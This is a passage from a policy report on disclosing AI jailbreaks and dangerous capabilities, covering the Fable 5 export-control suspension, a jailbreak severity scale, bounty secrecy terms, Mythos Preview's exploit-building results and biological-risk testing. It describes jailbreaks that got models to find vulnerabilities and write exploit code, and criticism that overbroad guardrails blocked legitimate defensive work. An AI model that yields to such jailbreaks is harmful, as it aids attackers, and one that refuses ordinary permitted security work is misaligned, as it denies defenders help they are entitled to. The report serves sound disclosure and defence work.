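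Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect less respectable motives. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so acknowledging a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. A record of known dangers might also help someone sue the developer, as legal scholars warned in 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though it later backed away. This shows that the company thought about liability, but it is weak evidence about why any particular email went unanswered, because an understaffed safety team would also fail to reply.

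### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic opened its cyber channel after a report about its safeguards led to a government order before the company and officials had agreed how serious the finding was. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which is one of those partners and also sells access to Anthropic's models, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

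On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on both models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order required Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

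Accounts of the report conflict. Anthropic attributes it to Amazon. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris calls it a third-party research paper that Anthropic showed her privately to get her opinion. The Atlantic, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), describes it as the White House's report. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris explains how it reached the government or whether Amazon told Anthropic first.

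They also disagree about whether it described a jailbreak. Moussouris says the researchers got defensive help with the finding, fixing and testing that security staff do every day. Anthropic treats it as a real but minor bypass that unlocked only routine defensive work that the safeguards block as a precaution. Every model the company tested, including several older ones and a competitor's, could produce the same demonstration, and many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

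Anthropic wanted the order lifted, which is a reason for some caution about its tests. Moussouris was campaigning against the order, but she had read the paper and has worked on vulnerability disclosure for governments and companies. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to end the model's suspension. Moussouris said her colleagues hadn't seen the paper, so the letter is good evidence of how the suspension was hurting defenders but weak evidence about the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, citing the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic.

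The case for acting fast is reasonable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If a jailbreak had given everyone access to those abilities, waiting 90 days for a fix would have been reckless. Officials can also reverse a suspension more easily than the damage from an attack.

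But that argument depends on what the jailbreak exposed, which officials could have checked first. In coordinated disclosure, the vendor reproduces a finding and judges its severity before anyone acts publicly. Here, Anthropic, Amazon and the government did much of that work after the order, over about two weeks of reviewing the evidence. If Anthropic's tests are right, officials could have learned within a few days, by privately comparing the model with others, that the finding gave attackers little they didn't already have.

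The government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, after being unavailable for 19 days. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, considered both the new and the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, even though the old ones' failure had prompted the order.

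Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour in the paper couldn't meaningfully be fixed, and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but its admission about interrupted coding work supports her second prediction. In July, she was still complaining that "trigger-happy guardrails" shut out defenders while attackers carried on.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

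Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a shared way to rate jailbreaks. Outsiders struggle to rate a jailbreak even when the claim is public. In a separate case, a researcher claimed within days of the launch to have got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Readers couldn't check the researcher's claim by running a demonstration, as they can with a software flaw, because they would have needed the answers, which nobody should publish if the claim is true.

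The Common Vulnerability Scoring System is a widely used severity score for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has drafted a counterpart for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (merely informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If it takes an attacker no further than existing tools, the assessors stop and rate it 0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum rating, which they may raise, for instance when the company has no quick fix, but not lower. Based on Anthropic's account of its own tests, Amazon's finding would probably rate 0.

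Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, even if it still worked, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

This makes sense for a government deciding whether to shut down a model, because a shutdown achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It works less well for a jailbreak that affects the whole industry. If one method works on eight companies' models, each company could say that its own model adds nothing to what attackers can get from the other seven.

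On the last question, how easily attackers could obtain the technique, one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0, while a public one gets full marks. These scores fairly describe the immediate danger, but Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how urgently to respond, so a discreet reporter may get a slower fix than one who posts the jailbreak on social media. Someone else may also soon find the confidential technique if simple combinations of public techniques can produce hundreds of jailbreaks. Project Zero avoids both problems by giving every flaw the same deadline.

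### Hazard or outside pressure?

Under the rules in the table, a person who reports a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 can eventually discuss it in public, but a person who reports a CBRN jailbreak to the same company may never be allowed to. Biosecurity offers an obvious defence of this difference. Hackers mostly ask about software that vendors can patch, and defenders ask many of the same questions. Instructions for a biological weapon have much less defensive use, and there is no equivalent of a software patch for the people it would infect.

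Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure instead, because after the June order Anthropic badly needed to show that it had a credible way to handle cyber jailbreaks. The dates fit their explanation, since Anthropic announced the new programme on the day the government lifted the controls, in the same post that reported this.

Pressure explains well why the cyber channel opened, but the hazard could still be why the CBRN channel stayed closed. The hazard justifies keeping weapon instructions secret permanently, and probably also prompts that might work again on a later model, but it doesn't justify concealing that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to block it. It is also a reason to warn other companies with the same weakness. OpenAI's agreement covers all communications, and Anthropic's covers resolved jailbreaks. Both restrict more than the hazard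 requires, even if the companies sometimes consent to disclosure.

Microsoft's work on DNA screening was at least as sensitive, yet its researchers published their main findings and restricted only the dangerous details. A company can keep biological details secret and still disclose how well it performed.

The division between fields also fails if one method defeats both kinds of safeguard. A researcher who reported the method through Anthropic's cyber channel could later publish it, but one who reported it through the CBRN bounty could not, even though the hazard would be the same.

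### Narrower secrecy and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose writing this distinction into the agreements. Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell governments and any other company whose models were affected.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, since some bounties run for only a month or two and cover a single product. They want companies to regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already has an agreement for this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement.

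They would also have each company publish its standard for grading reports, in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply it. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals. The company's leaders could overrule the expert, but the published statistics would show how often they did. These measures would make it harder for a company to grade embarrassing findings too low. In biology, though, a detailed public list of the answers a company considers most serious could become what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it would show attackers what to ask for. A company could publish the general criteria and show the full standard only to vetted experts.

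For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check reporters' identities, grade their findings by a common standard, and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would then have a limited embargo period to make fixes. Afterwards, the clearing house would help the reporter publish, pay a bounty from a fund the companies support, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

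Simultaneous notice would have addressed part of what went wrong in June. The government would have received Amazon's finding along with an independent judgement of its severity, while Anthropic was already working on the problem. Officials could still have issued the order, but they would have had less excuse for misjudging the danger.

The harder problem is what to do when the embargo ends and some companies have done nothing. CERT/CC's 2025 case suggests that this would happen often. Publishing the full jailbreak would pressure the slow companies but endanger their users, and could endanger everyone if it exposed weapon instructions. The clearing house could publish only a general description, which would do less harm but also apply less pressure. Publishing the figures on repair times is probably the best substitute, because it can embarrass a company without revealing how to exploit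 its model. This can't help much with an open-weight model, though, because its developer can't repair it after release.

A clearing house would also hold working jailbreaks for every major company's models in one place, making it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It would need at least the kind of access controls that IBBIS uses for the screening data. Because the companies would help pay for it, it would have to show that it could publish figures they disliked.

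### How FLARE-AI sends one report to many places

In July 2026 researchers from several universities released a free reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They had examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that these channels existed, and those who had found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

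FLARE-AI begins with a few questions about the kind of flaw, and the answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory. The tool then produces a report in a standard format that computers can read, with the details engineers need to reproduce the problem, such as the version of the model and whether the reporter used it through a website or another company's product. The reporter can download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing, or have the tool send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once.

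CERT/CC is one of the coordinators, and two of its staff helped write the paper. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a report sent this way goes directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. CERT/CC can then act as the central contact, as it does when a software flaw affects many vendors, so the reporter doesn't have to work out which companies are affected and find a working address at each one.

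FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send, but it can't make companies act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and say it depends on developers choosing to engage.

### When a fix doesn't last

A complaint from December 2026 shows why someone other than the AI company should check its fixes. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology news site, reports that a researcher found seven jailbreaks that worked on large language models, two of them on Claude. The researcher says Anthropic marked the reports of those two as resolved. A few days before the company went public, the researcher retried one of them with the same prompts, and says that it still worked and that Anthropic didn't answer emails about it.

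The jailbreak has the same name as one that CERT/CC published in April 2025 and credited to David Kuszmar, so he is probably the researcher. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Kuszmar (2026) had already called for slower deployment and more transparency because his methods worked on nearly all the major models. If the new complaint is accurate, one of those methods still worked on Claude about a year and a half after CERT/CC published it.

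This is one researcher's account, and CERT/CC rated the jailbreak as low in severity by itself. Anthropic may have decided that the answers weren't harmful enough to block. Or it may have fixed the problem in an older model and lost the fix in a newer one, which can happen because developers train each model anew. Software companies guard against losing fixes by running old attacks against every new version. An AI company could do this with every jailbreak it has marked as resolved, and a clearing house could repeat the tests and publish the results.

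### Legal protection for testers

Kuszmar and Barton-Cooper also risked being penalised for their research, a risk that most software researchers no longer take with a large vendor. Looking for jailbreaks means asking a model for forbidden help, which breaks the companies' usage policies. Many vendors offer a safe harbour for good-faith security research, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not cover jailbreaks, because many companies exclude them from the programmes it applies to. A tester who reports a jailbreak may therefore not know whether the company will thank them, close their account or threaten legal action.

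Companies could solve most of this problem themselves. Unlike the vendor of the hospital's software, a company that hosts its own model controls both the product and the server, so a single promise could cover nearly everything the tester does there. The company could extend its safe harbour to jailbreak research without offering to pay for reports or agreeing that every jailbreak is a security flaw.

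No company can waive the criminal law, however. The clearest example is the law on images of child sexual abuse, which can make it an offence to possess or send them, whatever the reason. A tester who saves such an image as evidence, or attaches it to a report, may be breaking the law. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database told people what to do in that situation. FLARE-AI now does too.

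## Reporting a dangerous capability in an AI model

A model keeps its dangerous capabilities after its developer blocks a jailbreak. If the model can break into a hospital's network, a filter may stop customers from using that ability, but someone who steals the model or finds another jailbreak can still use it. Developers often can't remove a dangerous capability without making the model worse at ordinary work, so people have to limit who can use the model, delay its release, or strengthen whatever it could attack.

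Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview is an example of why a dangerous capability is difficult to remove. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company did not train the model specifically to attack software. The skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing software.

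### Who can act

Before releasing a model, the developer has the most options and may be the only one who knows about the capability. It can postpone the release, offer the model to defenders first or warn the government. It also has to protect the model from theft, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. An employee or hired tester who thinks the developer is ignoring a danger may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. If they speak out anyway, outsiders can't check their claim because they can't use the model.

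Once a company hosts a model for customers, any of them may discover an ability the company missed. The company can still add filters, check customers' identities or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. But competitors may already have copied some of what the model can do. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, warned the US Congress about this in June 2026. Meserole (2026) explains in *The AI Security Landscape* that a competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, which passes on abilities without the safeguards.

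The developer of an open-weight model has to look for dangerous capabilities before release. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI gave them extra training to make them as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and found them still less capable than one of its hosted models. If somebody discovers a more dangerous capability after release, a report to the developer can improve the next model but can't change the copies people already have, so the warning has to go to those who could defend against misuse.

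An open-weight model therefore comes closest to a threat with no fix, though how close depends on the capability. Programmers can still patch the software flaws that a model is good at finding, but if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the people at risk have no such protection.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Uren wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. One of his examples is Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026. Independent testers found that it competed well with leading models on structured security tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren is probably right about the long run, but even a few months' delay is useful if defenders spend it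 repairing software.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026, *Project Glasswing*, describes Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete attack by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building attacks as one of the main reasons for not releasing it to everyone.

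Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It therefore first gave access to organisations that could repair important software. The partners in Project Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

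Anthropic announced the capability publicly but withheld the model and the details of nearly all the flaws. It also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card for a model it wasn't selling. The publicity may have drawn attackers' attention, but they couldn't use the model, and the announcement gave every software company a reason to prepare. The announcement also revealed less than the 2011 bird flu announcement did. Meserole points out that AI systems had been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024, so competitors already knew this was possible.

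The partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

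Their head start was short. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing attacks. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access, and the Glasswing partners are moving to one of them. Uren points out that legitimate security work and criminal hacking can look identical unless someone knows who is asking and why. In one case Uren describes, a hacker used two older hosted models in attacks on at least 14 companies, and the models flagged only ten violations of their providers' rules in more than 1,000 sessions.

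### Reporting thousands of flaws

Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Outside security firms reproduce a finding, judge how serious it is and report it to the software's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for Mythos Preview and its other models on its disclosure dashboard.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
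|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

A serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch, according to Anthropic's May update, but many maintainers were already overwhelmed by poor AI-written reports, and some asked the company to slow down. The dashboard had shown 421 patches in early September, and maintainers had since added about 26 a week. At that pace, they would need more than three years to fix the 4,458 flaws they knew about but had not patched. Businesses using an Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks,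 partly because they could fix the code without going through anyone else. Early access to a model therefore helps a company with its own engineers much more than it helps a volunteer who receives a pile of reports.

Anthropic's policy normally lets it publish the details 90 days after a report, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. Until then, outsiders can't examine most of its claims. To let them check later, it publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can practically work out the document from its hash. Once the document is public, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the document hasn't changed, since changing even one comma would produce a different hash.

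A matching hash proves that Anthropic had written the document by the time the hash appeared, but not that the flaw was serious. Outsiders can't check for a match until Anthropic publishes the document. The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash first appeared, so checking the timing requires an old copy of the list.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company was asking people to trust it, and that the data seemed fishy because so few flaws had patches. The lack of patches alone is weak evidence against Anthropic, since a busy maintainer can take months to fix a real flaw. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a more specific problem by comparing severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5%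 of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In Anthropic's own check of 198 reports in April, by contrast, the contractors it hired agreed exactly with Claude's rating 89% of the time. Maintainers may know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which would make their lower ratings more accurate.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He expected such cases to become more common as unreported findings piled up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. The rise may reflect widespread rediscovery, but Anthropic updates the list in occasional batches, so some of it could be older duplicates that were marked late.

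Attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, which VulnCheck treats as further evidence of hype. The low number could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that people repaired them before attackers noticed, which was the purpose of the project.

### How big was the jump?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills. It combines about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

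The review also suggests why some people thought GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equal. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview rather than the stronger one that partners received, and others were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. This explains much of the confusion about GPT-5.5, though Axios was writing about a specialised version of it.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their average for 2025. But they were also spending much more on searching for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantage here may be that it raises fewer false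 alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

Schneier had written a few days earlier that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers objected that he couldn't know this without the data he said was missing. Epoch AI's findings partly support his doubts, but he didn't discuss exploitation, where the evidence of a jump is strongest. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests of Mythos, called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Meserole told Congress that the new models were on trend and should have surprised nobody, although his organisation's members include the companies that make these models.

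The size of the jump matters because withholding a model gains little more time than the developer's lead over everyone else. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead and the trend continued, other leading developers would reach its April level around November 2026. Epoch AI's interval gives a range from July 2026 to May 2027. Open-weight developers would probably take longer. A company withholding a model can use such an estimate as a rough deadline for defenders, regardless of when or whether it releases the model.

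### Would the same approach work for biology?

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, thinks governments should not count on a repeat of Project Glasswing. Its August 2026 paper, *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, calls the project an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When Fable 5 came out two months later, officials improvised, reportedly giving Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign users. SecureBio argues that improvising would be far more dangerous in biology, where risks are harder to measure and understand, attackers have the advantage, and a weapon could reproduce itself.

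The essay also predicts that people will disagree about whether a model has become dangerous. Security specialists had long known which milestones to watch for, and a tester can see whether a model breaks into a practice network. But biological help comes in degrees, from explaining a textbook to solving a problem that has stopped an experienced scientist. SecureBio combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen with successive models. One reader asked how a higher score would show that a non-expert using the model was more dangerous in a real laboratory. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive, so it doesn't answer that question.

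Early access would help defenders less in biology than in software, which strengthens SecureBio's conclusion. Project Glasswing let defenders patch software, and each patch permanently removed one target. If a model could help design a dangerous virus, DNA companies could update their screening software, as they did after Microsoft's warning, and vaccine developers could start work. But two months would seldom be enough to develop a vaccine, and everyone would remain as vulnerable to infection as before. A company can release a hacking model more widely once the most important software is safer, but it might have to restrict a biological capability for many years, and the restriction would lose most of its value once an open-weight model had the same capability.

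The physical work required for biological misuse is a reason to be less worried. A model can attack a computer within minutes, but someone with its biological advice still has to obtain materials and make experiments succeed. Officials who see an alarming test result might therefore have weeks to investigate, and wouldn't need to give a company 90 minutes to respond. However, the delay doesn't help them withdraw advice that a user has already read or find a laboratory nobody knows about. Using the time well would also be hard without a system already in place.

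### The 2024 proposal for an early-warning system

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, had proposed such a system two years earlier in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. The proposal, which followed interviews with 66 experts, adapts coordinated disclosure from computer security. It covers only US companies and the US government.

The finder of a dangerous capability may be a company's own tester, a hired evaluator, a government scientist or an independent researcher. The finder reports the capability to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally a US government office with legal power to protect the people who report. The report names the model and describes the tests, their results and what the developer is doing about the risk. It leaves out trade secrets that a competitor or spy might want, such as how the developer trained the model.

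The coordinator decides how urgent the report is and sends it to the agency responsible for that kind of harm. A software report might go to CISA, and a biology report to the health or defence department. IAPS estimated that an office of 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

The responsible agency leads a working group that verifies the finding and brings in others who can help. The developer might restrict access, and a cloud company might refuse to host the model. DNA companies might change their screening software, and power companies might repair their networks. Some of these defenders could also use the capability, for instance to find flaws before attackers do.

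IAPS illustrated the process with a hypothetical model that suddenly becomes good at attacking critical infrastructure. Its developer notices the capability during training and tells the coordinator. CISA confirms the finding, and agencies spend the following months using the model to repair important systems. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

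Anthropic did much of this itself in 2026. It noticed the capability before release, talked to officials and used the model for repairs. But the company chose most of the defenders. IAPS's coordinator could have given more weight to organisations such as water companies and small hospitals, which Meserole considers especially vulnerable because their defences are weak. The coordinator could also have told the public whether the government agreed with Anthropic about the danger.

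Under this plan, a government that learns of a hacking capability may want to use it, as spy agencies have used unpatched flaws. Software disclosure largely avoids this problem. The coordinator would need rules to keep reports meant for defense from being used to plan attacks. The plan also works only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't use a model that has it. Releasing such a model openly would soon remove both conditions, so a report about an open-weight model is useful only if it arrives before release.

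### Reporting duties today

When IAPS wrote, a presidential order required developers of the largest models to send some safety-test results to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Many developers now share information voluntarily with CAISI. The Frontier Model Forum's six members can also tell one another about concerning capabilities. Meserole argues that strengthening these channels would be faster than creating new institutions, and asks for clearer guidance on what competitors may legally share. That may be faster, but a voluntary channel works only if the company chooses to use it, which is the same weakness SecureBio sees in Project Glasswing.

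California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using models internally, which can cover unreleased models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An alarming test result does not normally count as a critical safety incident, so the state would usually learn of it through the summaries.

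The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to give the office a detailed safety report on each such model, though the public may see only a summary.

Both laws make it harder for a developer to keep a dangerous capability entirely to itself. But their main purpose is to supervise developers, while IAPS's coordinator would also have to warn any DNA company or hospital that needs to prepare.

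### What the public learns about biological tests

Developers publish many of their biological test results in system cards (also called model cards), but they leave out the most dangerous material. In 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 included the scores from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, but not the plans themselves. People who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

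Scores can mislead readers who don't know whether the safeguards were on. SecureBio notes that some newer models score lower on its index than older ones from the same company because they refuse risky questions. Such a low score shows that the safeguards worked during the test, but the model's underlying ability may have increased. Estimating what a thief could do with the model requires results from a version without the safeguards.

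Companies also publish what they learn from watching real users. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes five cases, between December and August, in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of them, researchers sought help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of substantial dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern", who routinely got around its access controls. It said the cases did not show that Claude was about to enable an attack.

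The five cases are a minimum, because they include only the people Anthropic caught. The company acknowledges that intent is hard to judge, especially when a skilled user hides it. Readers can't verify the link to governments, because the evidence is in private account records. Publishing those records would expose users, some of whom may be innocent, and would show others how to avoid detection.

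There is a good case for withholding details of the tests too. Like details of jailbreaks, these could show attackers what to ask for, and a full answer would stay dangerous. The general result helps governments and DNA companies prepare, and they usually don't need the answers.

But secrecy also makes it easier for a company to be wrong or dishonest. It might exaggerate a capability to impress investors, or play one down to release a profitable model on time. Schneier's complaint about trust applies more strongly here than to the software flaws. Once the software is repaired, Anthropic can publish the documents it hashed, and readers can check its claims. A biological answer may never become safe to publish, so the public might never get to check it. A hash could still prove to a court or regulator, in private, what the company knew and when.

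Outside testers can check some claims without publishing the hazardous parts, as Britain's AI Security Institute did for Mythos Preview's hacking skills. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, with standard methods so that people can compare the results. SecureBio also wants legal protection for developers that submit their models and deal with the risks found. It makes such tests, so it could benefit from the requirement, but it is right that companies often decide what outside testers may examine and don't have to act on the findings.

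California's law offers a smaller remedy. Developers may remove information from their published documents to protect public safety, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers still can't check the missing results, but they know something is missing, and an investigator can later ask to see it.

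## Which rules and habits fit AI work

Laws and company policies still leave most disclosure decisions to the person who has just found something. Five questions can help that person decide: whether anyone can fix the problem, how soon they can fix it, whether others would find it anyway, whether the finder can warn defenders without giving them the details, and whether anyone could undo the disclosure.

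A disclosure deadline makes sense only if someone can fix the problem before it passes. If others would soon find the same thing, silence gains little time and defenders need to hear early. If defenders can act on a general warning, the details can stay private. Because publication can't be undone, the finder should normally start by telling the smallest group that can act, and tell more people if that fails. Even a private report can be hard to contain. One expert told Atanda and colleagues that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even if officials share it only with those who need it.

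The table gives likely answers for four situations, though a particular case could differ.

| Question | Hosted model's safeguards fail | Unreleased model gives biological help | Open-weight model gives the same help | New method raises a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone fix it? | The company | The developer can hold the model back | Nobody can repair the copies | No |
| How soon? | Days or weeks | Before release | Months for DNA screening, years for most medical defences | There is no fix to wait for |
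| Would others find it? | Probably soon | Yes, as rival models catch up | Yes, anyone with a copy can look | Probably, but it is hard to say when |
| Can defenders act without the details? | Everyone except the company | Mostly | Mostly | No, testers need the method |
| Could anyone undo publication? | A fix makes most of it harmless | No | No | No |

### A tester gets past a hosted model's safeguards

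Suppose an outside tester finds that a company's chatbot answers weapons questions that its filters should block. The tester should stop as soon as the failure is clear. A few lines of the chatbot's output are enough to show that the filter failed, and the company can reproduce the rest on its own systems.

The tester should report the problem to the company within a day or so, include the prompts but not the hazardous answers, and say when they will publish. Thirty days is reasonable for a hosted model, since Anthropic blocked the Fable 5 jailbreak faster than that and will soon hold other vendors to the same limit for serious flaws.

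How much the tester publishes should depend on what the jailbreak unlocked. If it only unlocked help with software security and the company has blocked it, the tester can publish the full method so that other testers can learn from it. If it unlocked help with biological or chemical weapons, the tester should leave out the prompts, because similar ones may work on the company's next model or a competitor's. The tester should still report that the jailbreak existed, which models it worked on and how long the fix took.

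If nobody replies within two weeks, the tester should take the report to CERT/CC and to any other company whose model has the same weakness. If the 30 days pass without a fix, the tester is right to publish a general warning, which gives attackers little new information because everyone knows that people jailbreak these models. Publishing working prompts that get weapons advice from the model would be wrong, however badly the company has behaved. The tester can still apply some pressure by telling government testers, and by naming the company and the number of days it has left the problem open.

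A bounty's secrecy agreement may forbid even that. A tester who wants an exception should ask for it before signing. If the company refuses, the tester can report the jailbreak outside the bounty and go without the payment.

### An unreleased model gives serious biological help

Testing AI models for biological risks goes against biosecurity's normal habits. Bakerlee and Alexanian treat this work differently from a reading group's speculation because a developer can respond to the results by improving its security. In 2024 they noted that published tests had mostly measured whether AI made known kinds of misuse easier. They consider it generally safe to discuss how well models advise on classic biological weapons, but think that information about a model's ability to suggest new ones could be hazardous. An evaluator who comes across such information should tell fewer people and write less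 down.

The developer controls the timetable here, so the deadline should be the planned release rather than a fixed number of days. The evaluator should immediately report the finding to whoever decides on the release, in person or on a secure call, and ask for a written decision before any customer gets the model. A second evaluator should repeat the most important test, and both should check whether a search engine or an existing model gives the same help, because a false alarm could delay a useful product for months.

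If the result holds up, the developer should inform government testers and the companies that screen DNA orders. They need to know what kind of help the model gives and roughly when other models will give it too, but not the questions or the answers. The public can read the general result in the system card. A developer that keeps the model for its own use should still publish the general result within a few months, because competitors may soon have models that give the same help.

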